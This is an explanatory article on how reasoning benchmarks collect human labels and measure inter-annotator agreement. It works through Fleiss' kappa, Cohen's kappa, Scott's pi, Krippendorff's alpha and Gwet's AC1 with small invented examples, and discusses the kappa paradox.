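# Inter-annotator agreement in reasoning benchmarks: Fleiss' kappa, its conventional thresholds, and expert seed sets

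## How reasoning benchmarks get human labels and why agreement is measured

A reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of problems for testing how well an AI system can work through several steps to a conclusion. The problems may come from mathematics, science, logic or programming. Most of the systems tested are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and answer in words. A well-known benchmark is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that they built it because models had scored above 90% on popular older tests, which made it hard to tell which models were better.

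A benchmark score is only as reliable as the answers used to compute it, and people supply or check most of those answers. An *item* is a single unit to be judged, such as a question, a solution or one step of a solution. An *annotator* is a person who judges items, and a *label* is the judgment they record. The label that a benchmark publishes as correct is the *reference label* (many papers call it the gold label), and the reference labels together make up the *answer key*. If the key is wrong, a model can lose points for a correct answer, so benchmark makers usually report how well their annotators agreed. They often give Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance alone would produce, along with a verbal grade such as "substantial".

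### What annotators judge

The simplest judgment is whether a final answer is correct. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) had people check 2,598 model responses to questions that require facts from several passages. For this judgment, annotators saw the reference answer. They accepted aliases, spelling variants and fuller names, and marked refusals to answer as wrong. Two people judged each response, and they disagreed on only 8 responses. High agreement is easier to reach on this task because it mostly involves comparing two short pieces of text.

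Reasoning is harder to check than a final answer, and a correct answer does not guarantee that the reasoning is sound. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematics to read solutions written by models and mark the first wrong step, or declare every step correct. Annotators stop at the first error because it becomes debatable whether later steps are correct. For example, if step 3 finds x = 2 when x should be 3, step 4 may do flawless algebra on the wrong number, and two careful people could reasonably disagree about whether to call step 4 an error.

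Among solutions in this benchmark that reached the correct final answer, annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems from the GSM8K dataset and 51.8% of those to Olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. Annotators also disagreed more on the harder problems. For flawed solutions that entered the benchmark, the first three experts all picked the same step 66.7% of the time on GSM8K and 47.8% of the time on Omni-MATH.

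Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LSR-Ben*, applied the same task to 3,595 solutions in nine subfields of science and logic, and also had annotators name the type of error. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Correctness*, asked three experts for one verdict, correct or incorrect, on a model's whole chain of reasoning about a coding task, while Chu and colleagues had annotators judge every substantive step. The choice of item affects measured agreement. Chu's annotators gave the same verdict on 95.1% of steps, but because a response contains several steps, they disagreed about the soundness of at least one step in 22.9% of responses.

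Annotators may also have to judge the question itself. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rechecked all 2,500 items of Humanity's Last Exam. A problem counted as valid if it was well posed, self-consistent and specified fully enough to have a unique or properly qualified solution. An answer counted as valid if it was correct for the problem as stated, including its units and format. By these definitions, 668 items passed unchanged, 1,143 needed revision, and the checkers could not settle the remaining 689.

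Chu and colleagues ran a similar screen before their main study, on 1,300 questions from three existing benchmarks. They kept a question only if the passages supplied with it supported a single answer and that answer matched the reference answer. They rejected 434 questions, about a third of the sample. In 165 cases the passages lacked a link that the reasoning needed, and in 155 the question was ambiguous or badly posed. In another 34, the passages supported a single answer but the answer key had a different one. Most of the rejected questions (345) came from MuSiQue, the benchmark that supplied the largest share of the sample.

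Written proofs need finer grades than right or wrong, so graders award points. In *IMProofBench*, Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) asked research mathematicians to score proofs from 0 (no progress) to 3 (a full solution). *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) uses the 0 to 7 scale of the mathematics competitions its problems come from. *QEDBENCH* (2026) has six unevenly spaced levels between 0 and 1. A proof with a fundamental logical failure earns 0.25, and one with only lapses in exposition earns 0.9.

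Graders have more room to disagree when a scale has more levels. When several mathematicians graded the same IMProofBench answers, they gave identical scores in 56.2% of cases and came within one point in 89.6%. Agreement within one point is a loose standard on a scale with only four values, since it treats minor and major progress as nearly the same. With points, unlike plain labels, some disagreements are also worse than others. The difference between a 2 and a 3 is minor, while a 0 against a 3 means that one grader has misread the proof. The basic form of Fleiss' kappa counts every mismatch equally.

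### The usual sequence of work

Most careful projects begin with written guidelines that tell annotators which label fits which case. Even experts need guidelines. Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026), in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, point out that people with ample knowledge of a field still apply it differently when they label actual text. Good guidelines are also hard to write. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a language model, cites an analysis of guidelines from major language-processing conferences in which 77% had at least one of eight recurring weaknesses, including ambiguous definitions, unclear rating scales and silence about edge cases.

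Next, experts label a small batch of items, called a *seed set*, with particular care. They use it to test the guidelines, and it can later be used to train and test other annotators. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024) recommend in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* that such early batches include many difficult and borderline cases, because a flawed rule is hard to fix after thousands of items have been labeled.

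*FREA* (2026), a benchmark about whether proposed chemical reactions would work, is a small-scale example of the trial stage. Its two annotators, a pharmacy faculty member and a postdoctoral chemist, first labelled 50 proposals using a draft guideline. They then discussed their disagreements cause by cause and amended the guideline before the main work began.

Projects then train their annotators. Many rely on *junior annotators*, who have less expertise in the subject or the task than the experts in charge. In the traditional arrangement that Kim and colleagues describe, newcomers label a few documents that experts have already labelled, and the project compares the two sets of labels. If they match poorly, the organisers retrain the newcomers or, preferably, rewrite the guidelines. Senior annotators may also have to qualify. Zheng and colleagues gave their doctoral-level annotators an examination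 and a tutorial.

In the main round, at least two people label each item without seeing each other's work. Some projects include *control items*, which already have an expert label, to catch annotators who are careless or whose standards are drifting. Chu and colleagues also had annotators judge the reasoning steps first, with the model's final answer and the reference answer hidden, so that knowing the answers could not influence their judgement of the steps.

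The organisers measure agreement at this point, before the annotators discuss their labels. After a discussion, matching labels show that the discussion worked, but they are little evidence that the guidelines would lead two people who hadn't conferred to the same label. *Thomson* emphasises this order more than any single step. *FREA* follows it strictly. Its finished benchmark includes 41 of the 50 trial reactions, but its agreement figures exclude them and cover only the 759 reactions that the annotators labelled independently.

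Sun and colleagues are less strict and let annotators who disagreed read one another's reasons and change their labels, over two rounds. All three annotators agree on between 72.0% and 92.1% of the published items, depending on the subfield. Sun and colleagues present this as evidence that the exchange works, so the figures apparently describe labels after the exchange and should not be compared with *FREA*'s.

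Last, the project combines the labels for each item into one. It may take a vote or use *adjudication*, which means settling a disagreement by discussion or by a senior person's decision. Adjudication is a substantial part of the work. In the study by Chu and colleagues, 31.7% of responses went to an adjudicator, nearly all because the two annotators disagreed. When Li's experts found that a dispute came from an unclear rule, they rewrote the rule and relabelled the affected items. Klie and colleagues recommend repeating the whole process, one batch of items at a time, until the quality is good enough to publish.

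It is hard to say how many benchmark makers work this way. Klie and colleagues reviewed 591 publications that introduced text datasets, 314 of which reported human labelling or checking. They judged the quality control to be good or excellent in a majority, and subpar in 30%. The publications rarely mentioned annotator training or pilot studies, and readers can't tell whether the projects skipped these steps or just didn't report them.

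### Why consistency stands in for correctness

Some items can be checked by running a program's tests or having a computer redo a sum. No comparable check exists for which step in a page of written reasoning is the first bad one, whether an exam question is clear, or whether a proof deserves 2 points or 3. The best evidence available for these is the considered opinion of competent people, so an annotator's label can only be checked against another annotator's label.

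*Reliability* is the degree to which labelling again would give the same labels, while *validity* is the degree to which the labels are correct or capture what they are meant to capture. Klie and colleagues note that researchers cannot measure validity directly, so they measure reliability instead. Klie and colleagues also divide reliability into parts. A process is reproducible if different people get the same results from the same guidelines, and stable if its labels do not drift over time. Agreement between annotators mainly measures reproducibility. To detect drift, a project would have to give annotators items they had already labelled.

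Researchers can measure agreement in place of correctness because disagreement points to a problem with the labels. Artstein and Poesio (2008) argue in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that if two annotators label the same item differently, either at least one of them is wrong or the labels do not suit the material. Widespread disagreement therefore undermines any claim that the answer key is correct. Widespread agreement removes that objection but does not prove the key correct, since annotators can make the same mistake. Artstein and Poesio compare them to two witnesses of the same event, who may share a prejudice, tell the same story, and both be wrong.

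James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus* that oversimplified or biased guidelines can raise agreement. For example, if a reasoning benchmark's guidelines told annotators to call a solution sound whenever its final answer is right, annotators would agree almost perfectly. But on the Omni-MATH solutions that Zheng and colleagues examined, they would mislabel about half of those with correct answers.

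Shared materials carry a similar risk. Zheng and colleagues gave their annotators the reference solutions because even doctoral students hesitated over Olympiad problems without them. But a mistake in a reference solution can lead three experts to the same wrong label.

Low agreement is also weak evidence of poor annotation. James points out that it may reflect real ambiguity in the items, in which case blaming the annotators, or drilling them until they conform, would hide that ambiguity. The design of *TripleGrader* (2026), a tool with which people grade short factual statements extracted from a text, reflects this distinction. It reports a kappa to summarize how consistently graders apply the criteria, but does not use it to decide which statements enter the benchmark.

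### Ten solutions and three annotators

The calculations use a small invented example. Three annotators, A, B and C, read ten model-written solutions to mathematics problems. They work separately from the same guidelines and mark each solution "sound" if every step follows, or "flawed" if at least one does not. The set-up is similar to that of Li and colleagues, but much smaller.

| Solution | A | B | C |
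|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sound | sound | sound |
| 2 | sound | sound | sound |
| 3 | flawed | flawed | flawed |
| 4 | sound | sound | flawed |
| 5 | sound | sound | sound |
| 6 | flawed | sound | flawed |
| 7 | sound | sound | sound |
| 8 | sound | flawed | sound |
| 9 | flawed | flawed | flawed |
| 10 | sound | sound | sound |

The annotators disagreed on solutions 4, 6 and 8. On solution 4, C may have caught an error that A and B missed, or may have objected to a step that was correct but terse. The table doesn't show which, and solution 5 could still have a mistake in its second line even though all three annotators passed it.

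## How Fleiss' kappa is calculated

Fleiss' kappa compares how often annotators agreed with how often they would agree if their labels were unrelated to the items. The calculation requires only the number of annotators who chose each label for each item. The table gives those counts for the ten invented solutions, except that all three annotators now mark solution 10 as flawed instead of sound, which makes the two labels almost equally common. The original row is restored after the calculation because it changes the result.

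| Solutions | Annotators choosing "sound" | Annotators choosing "flawed" | Agreeing pairs, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 5, 7 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3, 9, 10 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 4, 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

### From counts to kappa

Let $N$ be the number of items (here 10), $n$ the number of annotators who label each item (3) and $k$ the number of possible labels (2). Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of annotators who gave item $i$ the label $j$. Agreement on a single item is the share of annotator pairs who chose the same label:

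$$P_i = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

The denominator counts every pair of annotators twice, once in each order, and the sum counts matching pairs the same way. On solution 4, A and B chose "sound" and C chose "flawed", so $P_4 = (2 \times 1 + 1 \times 0)/(3 \times 2) = 1/3$. A unanimous item has $P_i = 1$.

Observed agreement is the mean of these values. Seven items are unanimous and three are split, so

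$$\bar{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P_i = \frac{7 \times 1 + 3 \times \tfrac{1}{3}}{10} = 0.80$$

As Artstein and Poesio point out, averaging the agreement of each pair of annotators gives the same number. A and B agree on 8 of 10 solutions, A and C on 9, and B and C on 7, for an average of 8 out of 10.

Chance agreement comes from the label shares. Pool all 30 labels, ignoring who gave them and to which item, and let $p_j$ be the share that are label $j$:

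$$p_j = \frac{1}{Nn}\sum_{i=1}^{N} n_{ij}, \qquad P_e = \sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j^2$$

"Sound" makes up 17 of the 30 labels and "flawed" the other 13. If two annotators each picked a label at random in these proportions, both would pick "sound" with probability $(17/30)^2$ and both "flawed" with probability $(13/30)^2$. The sum is $P_e = 0.509$. Kappa is then

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.509}{1 - 0.509} = 0.59$$

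The denominator, 0.491, is the most by which agreement could exceed chance. The annotators' agreement exceeded chance by 0.291, which is 59% of that maximum. This does not mean that 59% of the labels are correct or that annotators agreed 59% of the time.

Kappa is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree exactly as often as chance predicts. It can also be negative, and its minimum depends on the study design. With three annotators and two labels, at least one of the three pairs of annotators must agree on each item, so observed agreement cannot fall below 1/3. If the labels are equally common, the lowest possible kappa is −1/3. If every annotator calls every solution sound, $P_e$ is 1 and the formula divides zero by zero, so kappa is undefined even though the annotators agree on every item.

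If all annotators label solution 10 "sound" again, as in the original table, observed agreement is still 0.80. But "sound" now makes up 20 of the 30 labels, so chance agreement rises to 0.556 and kappa falls to 0.55. Unequal label shares can lower kappa much further than this, and some alternatives, such as Gwet's AC1, calculate chance agreement differently to limit the effect.

A kappa from ten items is also very imprecise. Gwet (2020), in *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*, derived a standard error from how much individual items differ in their contribution to kappa. For the example with kappa 0.59, it gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.12 to beyond the maximum of 1. Many researchers instead use a formula published in 1979 by Fleiss and two colleagues, which is built into SPSS and other statistical packages. That formula is valid only for testing whether agreement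 is no better than chance. Gwet drew repeated samples of 10 to 50 items from a simulated population whose kappa was 0.56. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 56% to 60% of the time with the 1979 formula, and 93% to 95% of the time with Gwet's.

### What counts as chance

Raw agreement is hard to compare between tasks because it depends on the number of labels. Two people who guess evenly between two labels will agree on about half the items, and with three labels they will agree on about a third. William Scott objected in 1955 that percentage agreement is "biased in favor of dimensions with a small number of categories" (quoted in Artstein and Poesio). Subtracting chance agreement is meant to remove this bias. The corrected score is zero when annotators agree only as often as they would by labelling at random. This doesn't assume that trained mathematicians actually mark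 proofs at random, and statisticians have calculated chance agreement in different ways.

Artstein and Poesio compare three agreement coefficients on a dataset in which two annotators sort 100 dialogue utterances into statements and requests for information. The annotators agree on 70 utterances, labeling 20 as statements and 50 as requests. Annotator A uses "statement" 30 times, and annotator B uses it 40 times. All three coefficients use the same final formula as Fleiss' kappa and the same observed agreement of 0.70, and differ only in how they calculate chance agreement.

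| Coefficient | How annotators would label by chance | Chance agreement | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| S (Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein, 1954) | Every label is equally likely | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.500 | 0.400 |
| Pi (Scott, 1955) | Both annotators follow the pooled label shares | 0.35² + 0.65² = 0.545 | 0.341 |
| Kappa (Cohen, 1960) | Each annotator follows their own label shares | 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.540 | 0.348 |

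Scott noticed that a project can raise S just by adding labels that nobody uses. If the guidelines for these utterances had offered a third label that neither annotator chose, chance agreement would drop to 1/3 and S would rise from 0.40 to 0.55. Scott avoided this by estimating the shares from the labels that annotators gave.

According to *Kappa Statistic is not Satisfactory for Assessing the Extent of Agreement*, a later critique, Jacob Cohen objected that Scott had pooled the two annotators' data when computing chance agreement. Cohen's own coefficient keeps their data separate, so a strict annotator and a lenient one each have their own baseline.

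The difference between Cohen's and Scott's chance agreement barely matters in the table, because the two annotators have similar habits, but it matters more when one annotator is much stricter. Suppose two people check 100 solutions. One marks 20 as flawed, and the other marks the same 20 and 40 more, so they agree on 60 of the 100. Cohen's chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.44, which gives a kappa of 0.29. Scott's pooled share of "flawed" is 40%, so chance agreement is 0.52 and pi is 0.17.

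Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, consider this a serious fault in Cohen's coefficient. They argue that a consistent difference in strictness is evidence of unreliable labels, so a measure of reliability shouldn't reward it. Artstein and Poesio are less troubled because they think the two coefficients measure different things. Cohen's baseline concerns the particular people who did the labelling, while Scott's concerns arbitrary annotators. They also reject the common claim that pi works only when annotators use the labels in similar proportions.

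For a benchmark, the pooled baseline seems the better choice. The answer key is supposed to be valid no matter who labelled the items, so a large difference in annotators' strictness should count against the key.

### Why Fleiss' kappa is really a pi

In 1971, Joseph Fleiss extended this family to more than two annotators. He called his statistic kappa, but it calculates chance agreement from the pooled label shares, as Scott's pi does. Gwet notes that with two annotators the formula gives Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa. On the dialogue data, it would give 0.341.

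The name is odd because Fleiss knew Cohen's coefficient well. *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa* (Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt, 1969) corrected the published formulas for its standard error two years before Fleiss introduced his own kappa. Davies and Fleiss published a true extension of Cohen's kappa to several annotators in 1982.

The label stuck, and later attempts to clarify it added to the confusion. Siegel and Castellan's 1988 textbook renamed the coefficient K but used the Greek letter kappa for the quantity that K estimates. In 1996 Carletta, relying on that textbook, urged computational linguists to adopt the statistic and called it kappa. Artstein and Poesio trace the field's usage to this proposal. In papers on language data, "kappa" usually refers to Fleiss' coefficient. The confusion continues in James's 2026 guide to choosing agreement measures, which describes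 Fleiss' kappa as a generalisation of Cohen's, although the same passage also mentions its equivalence to Scott's pi.

In many projects the mix-up barely changes the value. In the ten-solution example, the three annotators mark similar numbers of solutions as flawed (4, 4 and 5). Calculating chance agreement separately for each pair, as Cohen's kappa does, gives 0.595, while Fleiss' formula gives 0.593. The difference becomes important when annotators vary in strictness, as in the 20-against-60 case, so a benchmark paper should name the formula it used as well as the value.

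### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha, which Klaus Krippendorff developed for the study of media content, works with disagreement instead of agreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. For plain labels with none missing, $D_o$ is just 1 minus the observed agreement, or 0.20 in the ten-solution example. Chance disagreement again comes from the pool of 17 "sound" and 13 "flawed" labels, but with a small correction. Fleiss' formula amounts to drawing a label from the pool, putting it back, and drawing again. Krippendorff's leaves the first label out, so that no label can be paired with itself:

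$$D_e = \frac{17 \times 13 + 13 \times 17}{30 \times 29} = 0.508, \qquad \alpha = 1 - \frac{0.20}{0.508} = 0.606$$

For complete, unordered labels, alpha exceeds Fleiss' kappa by $(1-\kappa)/(Nn)$, which is 0.014 here. With 1,000 items and the same kappa, the difference would be about 0.0001, so the two are interchangeable on a benchmark of ordinary size. In a small pilot, the difference can change the verbal grade, since the best-known scale has a boundary between 0.59 and 0.61.

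Alpha with two annotators differs from Cohen's kappa, even when the labels are unordered and none are missing, because alpha uses pooled shares. For the strict and lenient annotators above, alpha is 0.17, about the same as Scott's pi, while Cohen's kappa is 0.29. Some guides say that alpha and Cohen's kappa are the same with two annotators, and James calls them mathematically equivalent under those conditions.

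In a small sample, alpha's small-sample correction can bring it close to Cohen's kappa by coincidence. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through ten items that two people labelled 0 or 1, and finds an alpha of 0.095. For the same labels, Cohen's kappa is 0.091 and pi is 0.048. If each of the ten rows appeared ten times, kappa and pi would not change, but alpha would drop to 0.052, close to pi.

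### Missing labels, ordered scores and step numbers

Fleiss' kappa in its basic form needs the same number of labels for every item, but in practice annotators skip items or leave partway through a project. Krippendorff's alpha can still be calculated from the remaining labels. It compares pairs of labels within each item and drops items with only one label, since there is no pair to compare. Krippendorff illustrates this with four observers and twelve items, where 7 of the 48 possible labels are missing, and obtains an alpha of 0.743.

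Missing labels can distort alpha even when it can still be computed. If annotator C had skipped solution 4, where only C saw a flaw, alpha for the ten solutions would rise from 0.61 to 0.73 only because the dissenting label was missing. If annotators tend to skip the items they find hardest, alpha will overstate how well they agree on the full set.

Ordered scores need a coefficient that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Cohen (1968) introduced one for two annotators in *Weighted kappa*. It weights each pair of scores by how serious the mismatch is. James describes the two usual schemes, linear weights, which grow in proportion to the distance between the scores, and quadratic weights, which grow with its square. On the 0 to 3 scale that IMProofBench uses for proofs, a 2 against a 3 would count a third as much as a 0 against a 3 under linear weights, and a ninth as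 much under quadratic weights.

Alpha can do the same for any number of annotators. The choice of weights has a large effect on the result. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five people rated how newspaper articles portrayed an election challenger, on a scale from 0 (a sure loser) to 3 (a likely winner). Alpha was 0.76 when the scores were treated as ranks and 0.48 when they were treated as unrelated labels, because most of the disagreements were between neighbouring scores and the unweighted version counted these as full disagreements. Both numbers are valid, but a reader who sees only one needs to know which it is. Researchers should also choose the weights before they look at the labels, or they could pick whichever version gives the best figure.

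Agreement is harder to measure when annotators mark the first wrong step, as in ProcessBench. Fleiss' kappa would treat step numbers as unrelated categories, so a disagreement between steps 3 and 4 would count the same as one between steps 3 and 12. Squared distance, a standard option for Krippendorff's alpha, would count them as 1 and 81. That is closer to what most people would want, though 81 may be too harsh. Annotators may also answer that every step is correct, which has no natural place on the number line, so whoever computes alpha must choose how far that answer is from each step number.

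Software such as the R package *krippendorffsalpha* makes it easy to use a custom distance, but justifying the choice is harder. Artstein and Poesio warn that when no distance is the natural one, different reasonable choices give different alphas for the same data, which makes the values difficult to interpret. A simpler approach is to report agreement on whether the solution contains an error at all and, separately, how far apart the chosen steps were in solutions that every annotator marked as flawed.

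### Conditions for a meaningful value

Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of labels for every item, but different people can label different items. The formula ignores who gave each label, so three annotators can label the algebra problems and another three the geometry problems. If a project brings in a fourth annotator only for disputed items, it should leave those extra labels out of the calculation. The agreement figures for ProcessBench keep the number of labels equal by counting only the first three experts on each solution.

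Annotators must also work independently. Hayes and Krippendorff require that they share the same instructions but not consult each other. If B had copied A's labels for the ten solutions, the project would have lost a third of its evidence, yet its reported reliability would be much higher. Only solution 4 would remain in dispute, so observed agreement would rise to 0.93. Because the label counts happen to stay at 17 and 13, kappa would rise from 0.59 to 0.86.

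Discussion inflates kappa too, so careful projects measure agreement before annotators confer. If the three annotators discussed solutions 4, 6 and 8 and agreed on each one, kappa would be 1, whether or not their answers were right.

Many projects have several people label only part of the data, and Hayes and Krippendorff say this part should be a random sample of the whole, or close to one. A kappa from the easiest hundred problems is weak evidence of agreement on the rest. They also require the items to be independent of each other. In benchmarks that label individual reasoning steps, steps from the same solution are not independent, because a single misreading of the problem can affect how an annotator judges all of them. Researchers can still calculate kappa over steps, but a confidence interval that counts each step as a separate item will usually be too narrow. Resampling whole solutions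 instead of single steps avoids that error.

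## Why the same agreement can give very different kappas

Two projects whose annotators agree equally often can report very different kappas, because chance agreement depends on how often annotators use each label. Observed agreement is 0.80 in every row of this table.

| Labels in the data | Chance agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Four answer options, all equally common | 0.25 | 0.73 |
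| The ten-solution example: 17 "sound", 13 "flawed" | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Ten solutions: 27 "sound", 3 "flawed" | 0.82 | −0.11 |

In the last row, three annotators unanimously call seven solutions sound, and split two to one in favour of "sound" on the other three.

The pattern is easier to see if kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, is written in terms of disagreement:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{1-\bar{P}}{1-P_e}$$

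The numerator, observed disagreement, is 0.20 in all three rows. With four equally common options, random labelling would produce disagreement 75% of the time, so 20% is a good result. In the last row, random labelling in the same proportions would produce disagreement only 18% of the time. The annotators disagreed slightly more often than that, so kappa is negative.

### How rare labels lower kappa

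Di Eugenio and Glass (2004), in *The Kappa Statistic*, give an example of the effect of prevalence. Two annotators decide what a speaker meant by "okay" in 100 places and agree on 90 of them. If the two possible meanings are equally common, kappa is 0.80. If one meaning makes up 95% of the labels, and the annotators never agree on a case of the other, kappa is −0.048. Both values would be the same for 10,000 cases in the same proportions.

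Kappa can fall in this way even when the annotators are equally skilled. In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, Gwet (2008) analysed two annotators who recognise both labels equally well and make mistakes independently. Their kappa changes with prevalence even though their observed agreement stays the same.

Suppose two annotators each judge 90% of sound solutions and 90% of flawed solutions correctly. They are both right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so they agree on 82% of solutions. Among ProcessBench's solutions with correct final answers, 51.8% of the Olympiad-level ones are flawed, compared with 3.5% of the grade-school ones. Gwet's model gives these annotators a kappa of 0.64 on the Olympiad-level solutions and 0.19 on the grade-school ones. Real annotators would probably be more accurate on the easier problems, but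 their kappa could still be lower there.

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests models that judge whether other models have followed instructions. Two people independently checked each response against every requirement in its instruction. They agreed on 92% of judgements, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.67. These figures imply chance agreement of about 0.76, as expected if the annotators marked roughly 86% of the requirements as followed.

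In a later round of checking, annotators agreed with the final judgements 95% of the time, and kappa was 0.87. Agreement had risen by only three percentage points, so part of the rise in kappa must come from a change in the mix of labels. The benchmark kept only responses that were clearly better or worse than another response to the same instruction, which removed many cases where every response met every requirement. In the finished benchmark, 74.6% of requirements are marked as followed, which puts chance agreement at about 0.62. If chance agreement had stayed at 0.76, 95% agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.79. The two kappas also measure different things, because the later one compares annotators with the final judgements and the earlier one compares them with each other.

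### The dispute over the kappa paradox

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described the combination of high agreement and low kappa in 1990, and researchers now often call it the kappa paradox. It is common in recent work on AI. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three domain experts agreed on 92.6% of their labels, nearly all of which were "correct", but Cohen's kappa was 0.067. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters gave the same score to 13 of 14 models on one attribute, but kappa was zero.

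*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports kappas of exactly zero for sets in which one annotator gave every item the same label. Cohen's formula always gives zero in this case. If annotator A calls every item correct, observed agreement and chance agreement both equal the fraction of items that annotator B calls correct. Kappa is therefore zero whether B calls half the items correct or 99% of them.

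The geospatial study also reports a kappa of zero for an attribute on which the raters agreed about all 14 models. The formula cannot produce a zero when agreement is complete, so the zero may be a software default.

Critics of kappa think such low values misrepresent careful work. In Gwet's main example, two raters both classify 118 of 125 people as positive and disagree on the other seven. Scott's pi is −0.03 despite 94.4% agreement. Gwet argues that pi and kappa are flawed because they calculate chance agreement as if every label could be a guess. When annotators can see that a solution is sound, their agreement on it isn't luck. Di Eugenio and Glass also find it unwelcome that kappa falls when one meaning of "okay" is rare. They would like to conclude that their two annotators agree substantially either way.

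Defenders of kappa reply that the low value is informative. In the skewed set of ten solutions, annotators used "flawed" three times, each time on a different solution, so the labels are almost no help in finding the faulty solutions. *Reliability and measurement error*, a teaching chapter on medical tests, gives a more extreme example in which two radiologists read the same 200 x-rays and each marks five as abnormal, but they never pick the same one. They agree on 95% of the x-rays, and kappa is −0.03.

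The example of two annotators who are each right 90% of the time also supports the defenders' case. When 51.8% of solutions are flawed, about 91% of an annotator's "flawed" labels are correct, but that falls to about 25% when only 3.5% are flawed, because most of the labels are then on sound solutions. The fall in kappa from 0.64 to 0.19 reflects this drop in the labels' reliability, even though the annotators are as accurate as before.

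The disagreement is partly about what kappa is for. People who want to know whether their annotators are competent have reason to dislike a measure that drops when the material gets easier. But if a benchmark tests whether models can find rare errors, it needs reliable labels on the flawed solutions, and high agreement on the sound ones can hide that those labels are unreliable.

Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed reporting agreement separately for each label. Agreement for "flawed" is how often, when one annotator labels a solution "flawed", another annotator does too. In the ten-solution example, agreement is 0.82 for "sound" and 0.77 for "flawed". In the skewed set, it is 0.89 for "sound" and 0 for "flawed", which shows the problem more clearly than a kappa of −0.11. Di Eugenio and Glass object that this adds too many numbers, which is a fair complaint about a scheme with ten labels but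 much less so about one with two.

### AC1 and S as alternatives

Gwet's AC1 uses the same final formula as kappa, with a different chance agreement:

$$P_e = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j(1-p_j)$$

The symbols mean the same as in Fleiss' kappa. With two labels, AC1's chance agreement is 1 minus the chance agreement in Fleiss' kappa. As one label becomes rare, chance agreement therefore falls towards 0 under AC1 and rises towards 1 under kappa.

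Gwet reached this formula by assuming that an annotator either knows the right label or picks one at random. With two labels, if at least one annotator guesses, the pair will agree half the time. The data do not show directly how often anyone guesses, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the labels are split, using $4p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of either label. This is 1 when the labels are equally common and 0 when all are the same. The reasoning is that if nearly all solutions are sound, frequent guessing would have produced many more "flawed" labels.

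S is simpler because its chance agreement is fixed at $1/k$. With two labels, it equals twice the observed agreement minus 1. Other names for this two-label form include the G-index and PABAK (prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa).

| Labels, with observed agreement of 0.80 | Fleiss' kappa | S | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four options, equally common | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 17 "sound", 13 "flawed" | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
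| 27 "sound", 3 "flawed" | −0.11 | 0.60 | 0.76 |

The three coefficients are equal when all labels are equally common. Otherwise, if annotators disagree at least once, AC1 is the highest and Fleiss' kappa the lowest. Switching from Fleiss' kappa to AC1 therefore never lowers the score.

The main evidence for AC1 comes from simulations. Gwet simulated two raters classifying people by a trait that 95% of them had. When each rater guessed 5% of the time, kappa and pi fell short of the true reliability by 32% to 40% on average, and AC1 by less than 1%. AC1 also varied much less from sample to sample. According to *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026), a 2022 simulation study by Konstantinidis, Le and Gao also found that AC1 varied less between samples, and recommended it for small samples with a rare label.

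However, Gwet's "true reliability" comes from the same model of guessing that motivates AC1. In that model, an annotator who isn't guessing is always right. But annotators often make mistakes about reasoning without guessing. An annotator who overlooks a missing case in a proof may be sure that the proof is complete, and two annotators with similar training may overlook the same case. The simulation shows that AC1 works well if annotators behave as Gwet assumed, but it doesn't show whether they do.

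AC1 can also be high when the rare labels are worthless. It is 0.95 for the two radiologists who never agree on an abnormal x-ray. According to *Multi-Label Agreement*, Vach and Gerke argued in 2023 that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model and so does not repair the original estimate. Adding an unused label also raises AC1, a weakness that Scott found in S. If the guidelines for the ten solutions had offered a third option, "cannot tell", and nobody had chosen it, AC1 would have risen from 0.61 to 0.73.

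Prevalence cannot change S, which is why *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* reports PABAK alongside its very low kappas. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports raw agreement, PABAK and AC1 but no kappa, because its validation sets are skewed by design. But with two labels, S is only raw agreement on a different scale, so it adds no information. The radiologists would score 0.90. James also criticises S for assuming that every label is equally likely, which is rarely true of real data.

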